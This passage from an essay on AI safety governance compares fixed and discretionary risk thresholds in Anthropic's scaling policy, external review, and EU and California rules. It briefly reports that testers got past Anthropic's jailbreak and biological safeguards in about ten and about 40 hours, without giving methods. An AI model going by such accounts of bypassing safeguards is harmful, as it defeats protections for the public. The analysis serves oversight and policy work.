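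A plan can also leave room for testers to discover dangers that nobody expected. It can set the minimum testing required, and testers can then run any other tests and act on what they find. But they should not use an unplanned test to overturn a worrying result from a planned one, unless they repeat the planned test with new tasks and correct for the second attempt.

This rule would produce more false alarms, because each extra test can trigger one by chance. But the company could check an alarm by registering and running a new test, so a false alarm would mainly delay the company.

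### Commitments to the wrong action

Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company anticipated the future well, but harder to do the right thing if it didn't. Safety staff may then spend their time on compliance instead of more important work, or try to satisfy the letter of a rule they think is unreasonable. Burdensome rules with small benefits can also turn people against safety measures in general.

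Karnofsky's main example is security. Many people understood the old policy to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its models from state-backed hackers once the models reached the next thresholds. The company's leaders thought the models had a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that level of security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

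One critic who replied to the essay agreed that the goal was unrealistic, and said Anthropic employees had dismissed this objection for years. The critic thought the commitment had also misled people outside the company, some of whom argued that the United States must beat China to powerful AI on the assumption that Anthropic could stop China from stealing it.

This is good evidence against promising a response that nobody knows how to carry out, but weaker evidence against fixing the criterion for deciding whether a model is dangerous. A company can register its test and cut-off while leaving the details of its future safeguards open. It can't leave the response entirely open, because crossing the threshold would then have no consequences, but it could commit to one it already knows how to carry out, such as restricting access to the model.

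Karnofsky thinks public targets work well when they are ambitious but achievable. He credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak, which required many busy departments to cooperate on something they might otherwise have neglected. The critic doubted that this made much difference to a determined attacker, and estimated that anyone could get past the safeguards with about ten hours of work. Others replied that the estimate was based on an example involving a chemical weapon, which the safeguards did not cover. A member of the team behind that example then said the team had later got past the biological safeguards too, with around 40 hours of work, and that the weakness had since been fixed. The target changed what Anthropic worked on, but it is less clear how much safer the models became.

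Another of Karnofsky's examples supports more precise rules. Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard required protection against sophisticated employees with authorised access to a model. He considers that goal unrealistic in the time available. If the standard didn't require this protection, he thinks the company probably met it even without counting one of its main new controls, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The standard was therefore either close to impossible or fairly easy to meet, depending on the interpretation. More exact wording would have exposed the disagreement before the standard applied.

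### Pressure on the people who judge

GovAI reports that Anthropic gave perverse incentives as one reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. Crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. The old policy also contained an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. GovAI thinks relying on this clause would also have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its models added little to the existing risk even when they added a lot.

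This objection supports the claim that people lean towards convenient verdicts. People who raise it disagree with supporters of fixed thresholds mainly about whether a company should take away the choice of criterion or make an unwelcome verdict less damaging.

Anthropic's new policy allows it to report that a model poses a high risk without automatically having to pause, which Karnofsky says makes honesty easier. GovAI also prefers this approach, but expects that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a release would attract less attention than a pause. Removing the automatic pause gives a company less reason to distort the risk assessment, but it also means the assessment provides less protection.

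Karnofsky felt the pressure he describes after Anthropic had replaced prespecified tests with an affirmative case, so its staff faced serious consequences and also had a lot of room for interpretation. A fixed test would have left them less to decide at the end. His experience is therefore not evidence that fixed tests distort judgement.

Fixing a threshold in advance would shift some of the pressure for a favorable result to earlier decisions, such as how hard to make the test and how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities. Registered reports ease this kind of pressure on scientists by guaranteeing publication whatever the results, but nobody can guarantee an AI developer that an adverse result won't hurt it. An outsider therefore needs to check that the test is demanding enough.

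### The grey zone

Karnofsky also argues that there are many situations in which a company can neither make a good case that a risk is low nor convince most people that it is high. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. He thinks a company that paused in this situation would look alarmist, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

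If companies will spend a long time in the grey zone, they need to decide in advance how to treat unclear evidence. Suppose p is the probability that a model is dangerous, D is the cost of taking precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, and H is the harm from releasing a dangerous model without them. If the precautions would prevent the harm, they are worth taking when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × D, or

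p > D / (D + H)

If the harm is 19 times the cost of the precautions, the precautions are worth taking whenever the probability of danger is above 5%. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, the cut-off for the company is 34%. Between 5% and 34%, the public would want the precautions and a company that considered only its own interests would not. These numbers are invented, but there will be such a gap whenever most of the harm falls on other people.

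The formula also supports part of Karnofsky's objection. If a pause costs ten times as much as extra safeguards and prevents the same harm, even the public should want a pause only when the probability of danger exceeds 34%. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that would come early enough to prevent harm and late enough to persuade governments to act.

A company could therefore set two thresholds in advance. It would add safeguards if it could not rule out danger, and pause if it had positive evidence of danger. His prediction about how people would react to a pause is a guess about politics, and he accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in other circumstances.

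### Where the comparison with science breaks down

A scientist whose plan turns out to be wrong can report the planned analysis and add a better one, labelled exploratory. Readers can then suspend judgement until someone repeats the experiment. But a company with a finished model has to decide what to do with it, and holding it back is also a decision, with real drawbacks if the model is safe.

Suppose a software fault spoils a preregistered test of a model's hacking ability. Refusing to correct the score would be foolish, but a company that corrects it after seeing the result may have looked for a fault only because it disliked the score. The company could publish both scores and explain the difference, as a scientist would, but that would not settle whether to release the model. It should repeat the test with new tasks if there is time. In case there isn't, the plan for a safety test has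 to include a rule for what to do without a reliable result, which most scientific plans can leave out.

Scientific mistakes are also usually easier to reverse. Other researchers can correct a false finding about naps, even if it takes years. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have already downloaded. A strict rule is therefore more valuable before a developer releases a model for download than before it gives a few customers access it can later revoke.

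Waiting for better evidence also rarely makes what scientists study more dangerous, though Anthropic fears that if it waits, less careful developers will set the pace. That is a reason to consider competitors when choosing a response, but competition doesn't affect whether a model has a dangerous ability. If a company lets competition influence that judgment, readers can't tell whether it thinks the model is safe or merely no worse than the alternatives.

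### Designs between rigid and open

A company can choose something between a completely fixed rule and complete discretion. Suppose it registers a threshold of 50% on a test of 100 hacking tasks, and its model solves 48. The table shows how six designs would treat the result.

| Design | What happens with a score of 48 | What the company can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test and cut-off | The model is below the threshold. | Nothing for this model |
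| Fixed analysis, open cut-off | The score stands, and the company decides whether it is dangerous. | Where to draw the line |
| Fixed default | The company treats the model as dangerous, because the test can't rule out a true score of 50%. | Whether to pay for a larger test |
| Free tightening, outside approval for loosening | The company can lower the cut-off to 45 at once, but needs consent to raise it. | Any stricter rule |
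| Independent judge | Outsiders decide, and can ask for more tests. | What evidence to offer |
| Affirmative case | The company makes an argument from all its evidence and judges whether it is good enough. | Almost everything |

Fixing the analysis in advance but leaving the threshold open suits a new kind of test, for which nobody yet knows what score would be dangerous. It stops the company from running five analyses and reporting the lowest score. But a company that sees a score of 52 can still decide that danger starts at 55. To prevent this, the company could have experts who have not seen the score study the tasks and set the threshold.

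Fixing the default in advance settles how to treat results too close to the threshold to call. A score of 48 on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points, so the true score could reasonably be as high as 56 (48 + 1.645 × 5). By this standard, the test would rule out 50% only if the model solved no more than 41 tasks. With 400 tasks, the model could solve up to 183, or nearly 46%, so the company would have a reason to run a larger test. Anthropic had no such default for its research threshold, so an estimate of 1.97 could count as less than two.

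Defaults also matter for decisions about competitors. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection, which it would lower only if competitors did not match it. It now starts from a lower level and will add protection only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether these conditions are met, so the default may determine what it does.

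Companies could be **free to tighten their thresholds but need outside approval to loosen them**. This would let them respond quickly to new dangers while making convenient changes harder. Anthropic currently requires its board to approve every change to its policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whether the change tightens or loosens it. Under the proposed rule, Anthropic would have needed outside approval for the change it made to its security standard eight days before it first activated ASL-3.

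It can be hard to tell whether a change loosens a rule, as with Anthropic's revised threshold for novel weapons. One solution is to apply the old and new rules to the same model and require approval if the new rule gives a more lenient result.

Karnofsky objects to any strong presumption against loosening a safety policy, and wants people to judge each change on its merits. He says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had thought later changes would face such a presumption. That is a serious problem for this design, because companies may avoid strict rules they can't easily undo.

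The critic replied that a company has not really committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. The critic compared Anthropic to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them. Karnofsky answered a similar complaint by noting that he had first pushed for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect. A slow process makes impulsive changes harder, but people inside the company still have the final say.

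One compromise would let companies loosen a rule without approval, but only for models they have not yet started to train. They could still correct bad rules, but the looser rule would not apply to a model that is nearly ready.

**An independent judge** can use discretion without having a stake in the result. Large clinical trials often have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who review interim results that the sponsor can't see and advise the sponsor whether to continue. The researchers usually set stopping boundaries in advance, but the committee treats these as guides and can also consider side effects or news from other trials.

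The nearest equivalent at Anthropic is external review of its risk reports. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. Reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the report and are asked to publish their comments within 30 days. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before the reviewers see it, and the reviewers cannot block a release. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

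Karnofsky is cautious about giving reviewers more influence because Anthropic could not easily answer an unfair review without revealing secrets. He also thinks impartial reviewers may be hard to find, since many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them. GovAI answers that Anthropic could help suitable organisations develop by committing to work with them, and that until then Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework". GovAI also suggests requiring board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level. This would be easy to do, though the board lacks the independence of a monitoring committee.

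Anthropic agrees with much of this in principle. Its policy states that the best approach is probably for third parties to oversee all leading developers and determine whether their safety arguments are adequate. Overseeing them all would also reduce the disadvantage to a careful company, because its competitors would face the same scrutiny.

### What European and Californian rules require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice published in July 2025, describes one way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The table compares the Code with the California law as enacted.

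| Question | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company set thresholds? | Yes, as measurable levels of capability, with at least one that the model has not reached | It must publish how it defines and assesses its thresholds. |
| Must it register the exact test in advance? | No | No |
| How must it treat uncertainty? | It must include a safety margin, which allows for weak elicitation among other things. | Not specified |
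| What if the risk is too high? | It must not proceed until it judges the risk acceptable. | It must follow its own framework. |
| What if it changes the framework? | It must record how and why, and give regulators the new version within five business days. | It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. |

The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it have a strong incentive to follow it, because regulators will presume that a company that adheres to the Code complies with the Act, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic expressed support for the Code, while Meta refused to sign.

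The Code only partly prevents companies from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release, although CSET argues that they cannot do so because they must define acceptable risk in advance. A company must complete its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, but by then it may already have the test results. The Code also lets companies update their frameworks and does not expressly forbid them from doing so after a test. Each company also chooses its own acceptable level of risk.

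The Code makes it harder to hide a convenient change. Each year, companies must assess whether they followed their framework and record any departures. For each model, they must give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed justification for proceeding, along with the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. They must also estimate when a model will exceed the highest level any of their models has reached, which gives regulators a chance to question the next threshold before a model reaches it. The public sees much less, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

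SB 53 relies more on publicity. A company must follow its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A published threshold therefore has legal force until the company changes it. But the law doesn't require outside approval for a change, and the 30-day limit appears to let a company loosen a threshold, release a model and explain the change afterwards. Because the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time of release, readers could learn that a model had passed before they knew the threshold had changed.

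The law may also discourage precision. A violation is easier to prove when a company's rule contains a number than when it refers to "meaningful" assistance, so a cautious lawyer might advise against the number. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California makes in implementing the law. It warns that governments may entrench ineffective policies by acting too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks by waiting. California could avoid much of the danger of acting too early by requiring more detail about how a company will test each model without dictating the tests.

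California's decisions will matter elsewhere. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that cover safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). One useful amendment would require companies to publish their justification for a looser threshold before they release any model under it.
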